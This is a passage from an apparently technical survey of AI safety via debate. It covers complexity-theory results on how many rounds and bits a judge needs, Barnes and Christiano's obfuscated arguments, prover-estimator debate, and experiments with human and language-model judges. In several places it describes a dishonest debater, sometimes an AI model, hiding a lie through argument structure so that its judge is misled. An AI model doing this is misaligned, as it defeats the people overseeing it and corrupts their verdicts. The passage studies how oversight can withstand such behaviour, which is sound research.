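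This limit applies to splitting, and another debate about the same question may be much shorter. Suppose a program searches through 2¹⁰⁰⁰ inputs for one that crashes some other program. Debating the search by halving takes at least 1,000 exchanges, but if a crashing input exists, Alice can name it. Splitting is based only on the fact that each state determines the next, not on what the computation is for. Nobody knows whether some fixed number of messages is enough for every computation with polynomial memory, which is the same question as whether the polynomial hierarchy equals PSPACE.

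These counts also leave out the debaters' work. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proves that this work can multiply with every stage when the debaters' computing power is limited.

When the judge asks private questions, one round, with a question and answer per side, is enough for everything in PSPACE, but extra rounds still reduce the amount of text. Kol and Raz consider a dispute over the output of a circuit of size s with d layers. Their one-round protocol exchanges about d bits and their r-round protocol about d^(1/r), each multiplied by a fixed power of log s. For a circuit with a million layers, the d^(1/r) factor falls from 1,000,000 with one round to 1,000 with two and 100 with three.

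The protocol also works by splitting, which gives the numbers in the table. The debaters agree on the circuit's input and disagree on its output. The judge picks about 2d^(1/r) evenly spaced layers and asks both debaters about each one. At some point in this list, the debaters agree on one layer and disagree on the next one toward the output, so the judge continues the search between those two. After r − 1 rounds, about 2d^(1/r) layers remain in dispute, and the judge uses the one-round protocol on them.

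The debaters answer questions about a polynomial that encodes a whole layer, rather than writing out the value of every gate in it. The amount of text therefore depends mainly on the number of layers and only slightly on their width.

### Reading a few bits of a long debate

If Alice writes out 999,999 states in a single message, the judge still needs to read only two of them. Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Debate Systems* (1995), imagine a voter who catches only a few bits of a debate between two candidates, and show that with the right format the voter can still tell who won. They also show, in *Random Debaters and the Hardness of Approximating Stochastic Functions* (1993), that a judge who tosses a number of coins proportional to log n and reads a fixed number of bits of the debate can settle exactly the questions in PSPACE.

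The coins determine which bits the judge reads, so the debaters have to write in a redundant format where a lie shows up in many places. Drucker proves in *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates* that if a circuit of size s describes an ordinary debate, the redundant version need only have a total length of about s, apart from logarithmic factors.

A judge that uses no randomness can let a debater point to the right place to read. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure how much this judge reads. They define the Debate Query Complexity of a family of questions as the smallest number of bits a judge must be able to read to pick the right winner under optimal play. The judge may use the bits read so far to choose the next one. The count includes bits of both the question and the debate, but the debaters may write any amount.

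The debaters can settle the output of a circuit with about a million gates, arranged in 20 alternating layers of AND and OR, in two ways. They can walk down from the top, as they did with the Sipser function, until they reach a bit of the question for the judge to look up. Or they can use the method from the earlier debate about a million-gate circuit, where Alice writes down the value of every gate and Bob names a faulty one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this second method cross-examination.

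| Method | Alternations | Bits the debaters write | Bits the judge reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking down the circuit | 20 | 20 | 21 |
| Cross-examination | 2 | about a million | 23 |

Both judges read about the same amount, but cross-examination replaces 18 alternations with roughly a million bits of writing. It also reduces reading when the circuit is deep and narrow, because the walk takes one message per layer and a million gates could form thousands of layers. Under cross-examination, the judge reads at most log₂ m + 3 bits for a circuit with m gates, whatever its shape, so doubling the circuit's size raises that limit by one bit.

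### Cross-examining the judge's own work

Deciding who won a debate is also a computation, so the debaters can cross-examine that too. Brown-Cohen and colleagues turn this into a general lemma that applies to any debate whose judge follows a procedure that a circuit with m gates can compute.

1. Alice and Bob hold the debate as usual, but the judge doesn't read it.
2. Alice writes down the value that every gate in the judge's circuit would have if the judge read everything.
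3. Bob names one gate. He picks the output gate if Alice's own record shows that he won, and otherwise a gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs.
4. The judge reads which gate Bob named, looks up its value and its two inputs, and checks only that gate.

If a full reading would have favoured Alice, she can write a correct record and Bob has no faulty gate to name. If it would have favoured Bob, she can't show herself winning without getting at least one gate wrong. For example, suppose the judge's rule is that Alice wins if (x AND y) OR z is true, where x = 1, y = 0 and z = 0. Both gates should output 0, but Alice has to write 1 for the OR gate to win. If she writes 0 for the AND gate, the OR gate is wrong because 0 OR 0 is 0. If she writes 1 for the AND gate, that gate is wrong because 1 AND 0 is 0.

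Suppose a judge needs n⁵ gates to read and assess a debate about a question of n bits. For n = 1,000 that is 10¹⁵ gates, but after cross-examination the judge reads only 53 bits.

Debates of polynomial length settle everything in PSPACE, and their judges have circuits of polynomial size. The logarithm of that size is at most a constant times log n, so a judge can settle any question in PSPACE by reading that many bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove a converse, that the questions judges can settle by reading so few bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a polynomial-length hint for each question length.

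A hint is involved because the definition allows a different judge for each input length, rather than requiring one program for all of them. A judge who reads at most ℓ bits has fewer than 2^ℓ possible places to look, counting all the ways the reading could go. When ℓ is a constant times log n, this number is polynomial in n, so a polynomial-size table can describe the judge. The debaters can skip any turn the judge never reads, so the debate also has polynomial length.

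The same count shows that judges can't read much less. If the answer can depend on every bit of a million-bit question, the judge must be able to look in a million places, which takes at least 20 bits of reading. Even a judge who tosses coins and can be wrong a third of the time needs at least 17. This is consistent with the result by Condon and colleagues, in which the judge reads a fixed number of bits, because they count only bits of the debate and not what the judge reads of the question.

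### What less reading costs in alternations

Cross-examination never needs more than one extra alternation, because whoever spoke last can include the record in their final message, leaving only the other debater's choice of gate as a new turn. Alice normally writes the record and Bob chooses the gate, but they can swap roles if Bob spoke last. A debate that settles Σ3 in three alternations therefore takes four with cross-examination, but the judge reads only a few dozen bits instead of the whole debate.

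Unless the hierarchy collapses, the debaters can't avoid this extra alternation. A judge who reads at most 23 bits can see about eight million different sequences of bits. A judge with more time, who knew everything except the last message, could check whether any of these sequences would let the last speaker win. In general, if the number of bits read is at most a constant times the logarithm of the input length, a polynomial-time judge can do this check without seeing the last message. So n alternations with this little reading can't settle any question beyond level n − 1.

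Cross-examination gives the verdict the judge would have reached after reading everything, so an argument that would have misled the judge then also leads to the wrong answer when the judge reads only the 23 bits. It also requires both debaters to know a circuit for the judge's procedure, and nobody has one for a human judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as open problems what happens when the judge is opaque, as a large language model is, and whether debates between real models need as little reading as the theory predicts.

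*Constant-Coin Complete-Information Debates for P with Arbitrarily Small Strong Error* (Gezer, 2026) proves that a judge can also check debates about any question in P with a fixed amount of memory and a fixed number of coin tosses, however long the question is. The debaters simulate a simple machine with several heads that read the question. At each step Alice reports what all the heads see, while the judge secretly follows one head chosen at random. If she misreports what a head sees, there is a fixed chance that the judge is following that head, and repeating the simulation makes it very likely that the judge catches her. The judge reads the debate from start to finish, and the debate's length grows polynomially with the length of the question.

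### When each message reveals one fact

In the debates described so far, a single claim could summarise much of a computation. The state halfway through summarises everything before it, and the value of a gate all the gates below it. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) studies debates without such claims, in which each message reveals one fact, or feature, of the world. Its model generalises the game by Irving and colleagues in which debaters reveal pixels of a handwritten digit.

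The question is about a quantity between 0 and 1 that depends on some of the features. Two debaters who know every feature each give an answer, then take turns revealing features for N rounds, one each per round. The model leaves out lies about features because an opponent could point them out and the judge could check. After the last round, the judge calculates the quantity's expected value from the revealed features, without accounting for how the debaters chose them. The debater whose answer is closer to this value wins.

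If the quantity depends on at most N features, N rounds are enough, because either debater can reveal them all without the other's help. With one more relevant feature, the judge's error can be as large as possible. Suppose the question is whether eleven unlikely events all happened, and they did. In ten rounds, the honest debater can confirm ten of them while the opponent brings up irrelevant facts. The judge still thinks the eleventh event probably didn't happen, so puts the answer close to 0 when it should be 1.

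Ten rounds are also too few to settle whether an odd number of eleven fair coins landed heads. As long as one coin remains hidden, the judge's estimate stays at 50%, which is off by a half whichever answer is true. If heads are rare, the judge becomes confident too early. Each time a debater reveals another head, the judge switches from near certainty in one answer to near certainty in the other, much like the judge in the vacation debate.

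Alice and Bob settled the same kind of question about a large data source by halving, which takes only 20 exchanges for a million bits. A feature debate would take a million rounds. Halving is faster because Alice could make a claim about half a million bits at once, and Bob could hold her to it. Kovařík and Carey expect that high-level claims like this will often make debates faster, and they suggest adding such claims to the model.

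A dishonest debater can also use up the available rounds. In one of the paper's examples, the dishonest debater reveals an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely fix. The judge's estimate drops to zero and stays there until the honest debater reveals the fix. If the fix consists of k separate facts, the honest debater needs k messages to answer one misleading message.

Feature debates work better when each fact is independent evidence for or against the answer. The judge can then add up the evidence in log-odds, and both debaters do best by revealing their strongest facts first. This lets the judge stop early without changing the result. Suppose the judge's belief is 5 units on Alice's side of the midpoint between the two answers, three rounds remain, and Bob's latest fact was worth 1.5 units. His remaining facts are no stronger, so he can move the belief by at most 4.5 units, which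 is too little to cross the midpoint.

The error also shrinks steadily if some features matter much less than others. Suppose the first feature can change the answer by at most 1/2, the second by at most 1/4, and so on, and each message reveals one binary digit of one feature. Kovařík and Carey prove that the error after N rounds is then at most 1/2^√N, with √N rounded down. This bound is 1/4 after four rounds, 1/8 after nine and 1/1,024 after a hundred.

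They also suggest detecting some unreliable debates, without knowing the right answer, by holding the debate again with the speaking order reversed. If the judge's final estimate changes by δ, optimal play allows answers that are wrong by at least δ/2. The test misses some failures, such as the example with eleven fair coins, where the estimate is 50% in either order.

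## What deeper debates demand of the debaters

Counting messages and words leaves out the work of deciding what to write. In the halving game, Bob has to pick the half of a disputed computation that contains the mistake. If the computation has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, he may have to run half of them before he can answer Alice's first message. The theory allows this because it gives both debaters unlimited computing power. When their power is limited, Alice may find it easy to split a false claim into parts while Bob can't work out which part is false.

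### Lies that neither debater can locate

Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048, a published number with 2,048 binary digits, is prime. Fast tests show that it isn't, so both debaters know she is wrong. But these tests don't reveal its factors, and no known method can find them in a reasonable time.

RSA-2048 is the product of two large primes, and the smaller one is below the number's square root, so Alice only has to rule out factors up to about 2¹⁰²⁴. She cuts this range in half and claims that neither half contains a factor. One of these claims is false, but if Bob could tell which, he could factor the number by repeating the process. He has to guess, and Alice then cuts the half he picked in the same way. It takes 1,024 halvings to reach a single number, and the chance that Bob guesses right every time is 1 in 2¹⁰²⁴.

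Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, used a version of this example in 2020 to describe what they call obfuscated arguments. Both debaters know that the conclusion of such an argument is false, but neither knows which step is wrong. Barnes and Christiano also give a recipe from logic that works for any false claim F. Alice finds a statement A that, as far as either debater knows, has a 50% chance of being true. She then makes two claims:

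- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

If A is false, the first claim is wrong. If A is true, the second is wrong, because F is false. Bob knows that exactly one claim is wrong, but not which one. To defend either claim, Alice repeats the process with a new uncertain statement. After two stages there are four claims, and each has a 25% chance of being the false one.

Each stage takes two messages. Alice splits the disputed claim into parts, then Bob picks one. If Alice always makes q parts and Bob can only guess, his chance of reaching the false claim after d stages is 1/qᵈ.

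| Stages | Bob's chance with two parts per stage | Bob's chance with ten parts per stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 8 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 6 | 1 in 64 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

With ten parts and six stages, the debaters would have to repeat the debate about 690,000 times to give Bob an even chance of exposing the lie at least once. If Bob had unlimited computing power, he would pick the false part every time, however many stages there were.

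The judge can't side with Bob whenever he says there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a long, correct proof. Checking a few steps probably won't tell the judge which kind of argument it is, because almost every step in the obfuscated argument is correct too.

Barnes and Christiano ran into this problem when people debated physics questions, such as one about a ball on a string. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every question they studied. For comparison, they expanded less than half of each of two honest arguments, and each already contained around 30 claims. The debaters' probabilities for the final claims differed by at most about four percentage points (100% against 96%). A judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure of a single claim to favour the honest side.

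They doubt that the factoring example would be a problem in practice, since the honest debater could explain that factoring is hard and that checking a proof about a primality test is much easier. They worry more about knowledge that comes from experience. An expert may rightly distrust an argument because it approaches a problem in a messy way, but be unable to show this to a layperson.

In Barnes and Christiano's analogy with complexity theory, debaters limited to polynomial time can establish only conclusions in MA. This is a version of NP in which the judge may toss coins while checking a debater's proof. More rounds would then not let a debate reach the many levels between NP and PSPACE. Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for mistakes, or robust enough to fail only when it contains many of them.

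### Writing out the whole argument

Doubly-efficient debate, from the 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, is for arguments small enough to search. It assumes that a person could check each of the argument's T steps and that the debaters have time to carry them all out. Bob can therefore find an error without guessing. If Alice misreports a computation of a million steps, he runs the first 500,000 to check her midpoint, then 250,000 within the half he disputes, and so on, for a total of fewer than a million steps.

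The name refers to limits on both the honest debater and the judge, but the dishonest debater may have unlimited computing power. The table lists the resources that three versions require, leaving out constant factors. S is the amount of memory the computation uses, and ℓ is the length of a question to a person.

| Version | Length | Honest debater's work | Judge's work | Questions to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
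| Halving | log T exchanges | T log T | S log T | a fixed number |
| Full record and one challenge | two messages | T log T | ℓ log T | a fixed number |
| Steps with random outcomes | T rounds | K² T log T | K² + ℓ log T | K² |

The version with a full record uses cross-examination, so the judge reads only the disputed step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest applying this to legal contracts, where a misplaced comma can cost millions. A person would read a fixed number of sentences from each contract, however long the contract is.

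The third version deals with human judgements that vary from person to person. Suppose the debaters are reviewing research on caffeine and learning, and Alice excludes a study as flawed. She states the probability that a person would call it flawed, say 3/4. If Bob objects, the judge asks a number of people. Alice wins if the share who call the study flawed is close enough to 3/4.

Debating one step at a time also offers a way to handle random computations, which Irving and colleagues left open in 2018. At each step, Alice states the probability of each outcome. Each debater then contributes a random number between 0 and 1, and the fractional part of the sum decides the outcome. Neither debater can steer the result if the other's number is random. But each step depends on the outcomes before it, so a million-step computation takes a million rounds instead of 20.

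The factor K measures how much small errors in the stated probabilities can change the final result. The protocol saves human judgements only if K is well below the square root of T. The constants are also large, so with K = 1, the protocol as written has the judge collect about 20 million answers to the disputed question.

If Alice can also supply a proof, doubly-efficient debate covers questions in NP, or in MA if the judgements are random. This is the limit that Barnes and Christiano expected. Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscated arguments by giving up recursion, the repeated splitting of claims that neither debater has fully worked out. For example, an AI system that writes a large change to a program would have to document how and why every piece works before the debate began.

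### Estimating instead of searching

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe a protocol that keeps the recursion but no longer makes Bob find the mistake. Each of its d stages works like this:

1. Alice, the prover, splits the current claim into q parts.
2. Bob, the estimator, states how likely each part is to be true.
3. Alice picks a part and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. That part becomes the next claim.

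After the last stage, a person judges the remaining claim. Alice earns more the further off Bob's probabilities are, provided she correctly identifies whether they are too high or too low.

Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten parts, only one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives every part a 90% chance of being true. Alice wants to pick the false part, where Bob's estimate is far off, but she can't identify it. Nine times out of ten she picks a true part, where his estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she obfuscates again at the next stage, his error shrinks to about one point. Adding stages therefore leaves Alice with almost nothing to win, whereas it helped her hide the lie when Bob had to find it.

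An honest Alice must also be able to win. Suppose her correct argument has 100 steps that must all hold. Bob can say that exactly one step is wrong and each is equally likely to be it. He denies her conclusion outright but is off by only one percentage point on each step, so Alice has no large error to point out.

The protocol therefore assumes that Alice has a stable argument, meaning that if the probability of each part changes by at most ε, the probability of the conclusion changes by at most ρε. If an argument has 100 steps that must all hold, ρ is 100. It is much smaller if the conclusion rests on plenty of overlapping evidence. The possible reward grows by a factor of ρ at each stage, so an honest Alice who eventually catches Bob in an error gains more than she lost earlier. If she has no stable argument, she loses even when she is right, but the protocol still discourages her from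 lying.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, corrected an error in the original definition of stability and proved that a suitable Bob exists. Apart from a constant factor, he needs a circuit of size

q · 2^(3q) · n · d² / η²

where n is the length of the question, η is the margin of error in the rewards, and each gate may consult Alice's strategy. The factor 2^(3q) is 64 with two parts per stage but about a billion with ten, so Alice can make only a few parts at a time. The proof also constructs Bob with a procedure that needs the true answers at every step. Nobody could run it, so training would have to find such a Bob some other way.

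Extra stages increase these requirements. The expected rewards of an honest and a dishonest Alice differ by about 1/ρᵈ, so training needs around ρᵈ debates, each with one human judgement, to detect the difference. The margin η must be small enough not to obscure this difference, so each further stage multiplies the bound on Bob's circuit by about ρ², or 16 if ρ is 4.

In a comment on the 2025 post, Barnes said that stability rules out arguments in which errors can accumulate, such as proofs that need every step to be correct. She added that the protocol doesn't solve the examples from 2020. Under the corrected definition, an argument with q essential parts has ρ = q, so the protocol allows it but has no advantage over random guessing. Brown-Cohen and Irving showed that stable arguments exist when there is enough independent evidence. They left open how often we can find such evidence and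 whether a person could tell that it is independent.

### Sampling the evidence

Li and colleagues' protocol covers the same stable arguments and guarantees that honest play is each debater's best strategy on every individual question, whatever the opponent does. The weaker guarantee for prover-estimator debate holds only on average over many questions and requires Bob to adapt to Alice's strategy.

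Suppose a claim counts as true if most of the 99 papers on a subject are correct and support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she is lying about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 1/4 chance of picking one she lied about. In general, if the claim is false and Alice says two thirds of the papers are correct and support it, she must be lying about at least a sixth of all the papers, and (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4.

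| Papers Alice says support the claim | Fewest lies if the claim is false | Bob's chance of picking a lie | Sensitivity ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |

In the last row, a single lie can change the majority. Bob may object that such an argument is too sensitive, and Alice then loses without further debate, even if she is telling the truth. She therefore needs an argument with more support.

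For other ways of combining evidence, Bob gives each part i a weight tᵢ. If changing the answers to every part in a set would overturn Alice's conclusion, the weights in that set must add up to at least 1. The smallest possible total weight of all the parts is the sensitivity ρ, which theorists call fractional block sensitivity. With 66 of 99 papers, he gives each of the 66 a weight of 1/17, for a total of 66/17, or about 3.9.

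Bob then picks part i with probability tᵢ/ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting all her wrong answers would overturn it, so those answers have a total weight of at least 1. Bob therefore picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ.

The debate continues with the part he picked. If it is false, Alice has to defend another false claim, and Bob again has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false part. After d stages, he has at least a 1/ρᵈ chance of reaching a false claim that a person can judge. Catching her therefore takes at most ρᵈ debates on average, while an exhaustive search would have to check qᵈ final claims.

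| Stages d | Debates with ρ = 4 (4ᵈ) | Claims in an exhaustive search with q = 99 (99ᵈ) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 99 |
| 2 | 16 | 9,801 |
| 3 | 64 | 970,299 |
| 6 | 4,096 | about 941 billion |

If Alice is honest and has a suitable argument, she never loses, so a single loss shows that her answer was wrong. To have a 95% chance of catching a lie, Bob needs about 190 debates with three stages or 12,300 with six, and each debate ends with one question to a person. The number of debates grows in proportion to 4ᵈ, where d is the number of stages. If d is log₂ n, 4ᵈ equals n², while 99ᵈ is about n^6.6.

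In a single debate, an honest Alice has to split d claims and correctly answer all q parts of each, which comes to 297 parts over three stages. Bob only has to understand her argument well enough to calculate the weights, whereas in the PSPACE result of Irving and colleagues he has to identify the false part himself.

### Why a better protocol may not help

Li and colleagues also prove that other protocols can't do much better if human judgement is a black box, meaning the only way to learn about it is to ask questions. For the proof, they treat Bob and the judge as a single checker who can see every claim in Alice's argument. They assume that every split has sensitivity of at least ρ and that each final claim requires asking a person a different question.

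If the checker asks m questions, there is always a way to change some of the human answers that reverses the correct conclusion but changes the checker's chance of accepting by at most m/ρᵈ. To be right at least 90% of the time both before and after the change, the checker must ask at least 0.8ρᵈ questions, or about 3,300 when ρ = 4 and d = 6 stages.

The judge in a doubly-efficient debate can ask just one question because Bob predicts the human answers throughout the argument. The lower bound counts those predictions too. Bob's work would grow as qᵈ for a full argument with d stages.

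The same obstacle appears without a second debater. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) let a judge question a single AI system about a computation that depends on human answers. If the result stays the same when up to 1% of those answers change, the judge can spot-check them. This takes about 100 questions, ignoring logarithmic factors, for each layer of answers that depend on earlier ones. If the result depends on every answer being right, the judge would have to check them all.

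A protocol could avoid the lower bound if it used more than questions and answers. Some interactive proofs, for example, use the code of the computation they check. Li and colleagues consider this implausible for human judgement, because it would essentially mean reading the code that produces that judgement.

If every part of an argument must hold, splitting it into k parts gives a sensitivity ρ of k. A million-step computation can be split into 1,000 parts twice, into ten parts six times or in half about 20 times, and ρᵈ is about a million in every case. In the halving game, more exchanges greatly reduced how much Alice had to write, but they don't help Bob if he can't tell which part is wrong. If an extra stage examines the evidence behind each part, such as the earlier studies a paper relies on, it can multiply the number of debates by another factor of ρ. More rounds can therefore add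 work for debaters with limited power, even in theory.

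## Experiments that varied the number of rounds before a judge

Researchers have to test whether longer debates help, because people and language models read whatever the debaters write, and more text may confuse or mislead them. In the theory, an extra message can't hurt because the judge can ignore it. Since 2018, researchers have run debates of one to six rounds with neural networks and people as judges. Where they compared lengths directly, language-model judges gained little or nothing after the first round or two. None of these experiments trained the debaters on the judge's verdicts.

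### Early experiments, 2018 to 2024

Irving and colleagues ran the first test with their handwritten-digit game, in which an honest debater and a liar take turns revealing pixels, either four or six in total. The judge was a neural network trained to recognise digits from the same number of randomly chosen pixels. The debaters simulated 10,000 continuations of the game before each move, which should have brought them close to optimal play.

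| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | With debate, if the liar can change digits | With debate, if the liar must name a digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Increasing the debate from four messages to six raised the judge's accuracy by 14.7 percentage points when the liar could change which digit it argued for during the game, but by only 3.7 points when the liar had to name a digit beforehand. Naming a digit leaves the honest debater with fewer possible lies to rule out, so a shorter debate is enough. Each message also showed the judge a new pixel, and two more random pixels raised accuracy by 11.2 points without any debate. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of a longer exchange from the effect of more evidence.

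The rules also made some lies hard to expose. The debaters could only reveal pixels that were part of the digit, so the honest debater couldn't show the judge a gap in a 5 to prove it wasn't an 8.

Later experiments mostly used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages, many of them science-fiction stories of around 5,000 words. The debaters know the story, but the judge sees little or none of it. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested the shortest possible format, in which neither side replied to the other. Writers argued for a right or a wrong answer in up to 500 characters and supported it with one to three quotations. The judges, 194 crowdworkers, had 90 seconds to look at the arguments, the quotations and the story.

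The crowdworkers did best when they saw the quotations without the arguments, and worst when they had only the story. A quarter of those who answered a follow-up survey said they mistrusted the arguments. Parrish and colleagues suggested that debate might help only if each side could point out the flaws in the other's case.

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up study, added a second round in which professional writers attacked the earlier arguments and supplied new quotations. Sixteen judges answered each question after the opening arguments and again after the counterarguments, with up to five minutes each time. For comparison, they also answered questions with only the quotations.

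| What the judges saw | Incentive to abstain when unsure | Correct after openings | Correct after replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotations only | weak | 74.8% | 74.8% |
| Quotations and arguments | weak | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| Quotations only | strong | 63.3% | 66.7% |
| Quotations and arguments | strong | 60.6% | 64.7% |

In the last row, the share of correct answers rose by about four points after the replies. But it rose by more than three points without any arguments, so most of the gain probably came from the extra quotations or from a second look at the question. The study found no significant effect of either the arguments or the second stage, although with 16 judges it could have missed a small one.

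In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the judge decided when to end the debate. All participants in the main experiment were people, and many of the debaters belonged to New York University's debate team. The debaters wrote their opening statements simultaneously. After that, the judge and the two debaters took turns, with up to 750 characters per speech, of which 250 could be quotations. At each turn, the judge gave a probability for each answer, then either ended the debate or accepted a small penalty to continue.

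The judge's score was log₂ p − 0.05t, where p is the final probability the judge gave to the correct answer and t is the number of extra rounds. If a judge gives the correct answer 80%, another round improves the score only if it raises that probability above about 83%. Without the penalty, the judge could keep going until the debaters had quoted the whole story, which would take about 55 rounds because each round could reveal 1.8% of an average story.

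These judges were right in 84% of debates but only 74% of consultancies, a baseline format in which a single expert argues unopposed for one answer. The consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. Debates were also about a third shorter than consultancies.

In a third of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had stopped after a single round or immediately after switching sides, so the debaters had no chance to respond to the judge's final reasoning. This suggests that judges sometimes need at least one more round than they ask for. We can't infer from this how accuracy depends on debate length, because judges stopped when they felt sure, and the longer debates were probably about harder questions.

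Khan and colleagues varied the length of debates from one to six rounds, with both debaters arguing simultaneously in each round. The debaters were copies of GPT-4-Turbo, which drafted each argument 16 times and submitted the most persuasive draft. Language models judged debates on 400 questions about stories from the QuALITY dataset without seeing the stories, and were most accurate after one or two rounds. As debates got longer, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy as a judge stayed about the same, while the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo became significantly less accurate after the second round.

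In consultancy, accuracy instead rose as the rounds went on. The judge could question the consultant between rounds, and Khan and colleagues suggest that asking more questions made the judge less inclined to agree. They still chose three rounds for their main experiments, so that debaters could attack in the second round and defend themselves in the third. In debates of that length, human judges were right 88% of the time and the best language-model judge 76%. They used only language-model judges to compare different lengths.

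In 2024, Kenton and colleagues extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated before judges that ranged from the much smaller Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro. Cutting the debate from three simultaneous rounds to one, so that neither debater could answer the other, had no significant effect on accuracy. Whether the debaters spoke simultaneously or in turn also made no significant difference.

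However, debate often had little benefit for extra rounds to increase. On tasks where the judge could see everything the debaters saw, a three-round debate was at best slightly better than letting a weaker judge answer alone.

### How much the first critique does

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) provides the most direct recent evidence. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver must work out a rule from examples and apply it to a new grid. One copy of a strong model proposes an answer. Another copy, the critic, may agree or disagree, and gives its reasons. The judge, a weaker model, sees both the problem and the answer, and labels the answer correct or incorrect.

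The short version of the debate stops after the critic's opening case, while the full version continues with two rounds of simultaneous speeches. In the consultancy baseline, the proposer defends its own answer with no critic. Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Full debate compared with consultancy, in points | Same verdict without rebuttals |
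|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | code | +14.0 | 96.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | logic | +14.0 | 99.2% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | logic | +15.7 | 94.1% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | code | +1.4 | 93.6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | code | −0.2 | 86.6% |

Debate significantly outperformed consultancy for the first three pairings but not for the last two. For those three, removing the rebuttals left between 94% and 99% of verdicts unchanged and had no significant effect on the scores. With Qwen3.5-35B as the debater, the rebuttals increased token use from 28,000 to about 56,000 per problem.

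*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) gives an example in which a single critique can be enough. A program had to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes added up to a given number s. The proposer's code rejected a request only if s was less than n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs and accepted the code. The critic pointed out the correct minimum and gave the input n = 3, s = 3, which is impossible because the smallest total for three nodes is five. The judge worked through this case, confirmed the error and rejected the code, which left little for further speeches to add.

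After seeing the critic's opening, the judges in the three successful pairings scored within three points of the critic, so they had already taken in nearly all the useful information it had. They also adopted its mistakes. Across all the logic puzzles, the Gemini critic endorsed a wrong answer 8.3% of the time, and its judge accepted a wrong answer equally often in full debates. For the Opus models, the figures were 20.2% for the critic and 18.5% for the judge.

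Most critics who endorsed a wrong answer had accepted the proposer's interpretation of the problem and checked the answer against that. The rules didn't allow debaters to change positions partway through, so a critic who missed a flaw at the start kept supporting the answer. More rounds of agreement were unlikely to reveal the flaw.

With the larger Qwen critic, the judge wrongly rejected 3.4% of answers both with and without rebuttals, so the proposer's replies didn't reduce this kind of error overall. The critic objected to correct answers on 3.5% of the programming problems, and rebuttals might have helped there because the proposer could explain why the objection was wrong.

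The critic's independence seems to matter more than the amount of text. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the critic with a second consultant who defended its own answer, the larger Qwen pairing did not do significantly better than one consultant, and the smaller pairing did worse.

The two unsuccessful pairings had critics that were no better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Their judges also did less of their own checking after a critic's turn. In a sample of correct verdicts, the gpt-oss judge had done its own checking in 82% of cases under consultancy but only 31% after a full debate.

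Elasky and colleagues describe a case where the critic correctly pointed out that the proposer's code failed when n was zero. This judge wrote out a table of checks that included a special rule for zero, which the code did not contain, and then confidently dismissed the objection.

A better judge also gains less from the critic. When the judge was the same model as the larger Qwen debaters, debate's advantage over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 3.3, because this judge did much better under consultancy. With the original judge, a simpler prompt also cut the advantage to 7.3 points.

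These results come from only five pairings, and from tasks where one counterexample can settle the question. If a critique of a research plan rests on a disputed assumption, the judge might need to hear the reply.

### People, weak models and cooperation

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues compared how people and language models respond to debates of the same length. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific and technological developments over three simultaneous rounds. The study included 507 people. Among those who individually judged a debate on a question they had already answered, accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With consultancy of the same length, accuracy went from about 51% to 49%.

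The same three-round debates that helped people did not help every language model. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, about the same as guessing. Neither of the other two small open models improved significantly. Carro and colleagues didn't vary the number of rounds, so we don't know whether the small models would have done better with one round.

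Some participants also discussed the debate in groups of two to four for up to ten minutes. Before the discussion, 63.0% of them had the right answer, and afterward 62.2% did. The other judges in a group had no expert knowledge to contribute, so this result is weaker evidence about the value of another round between the debaters.

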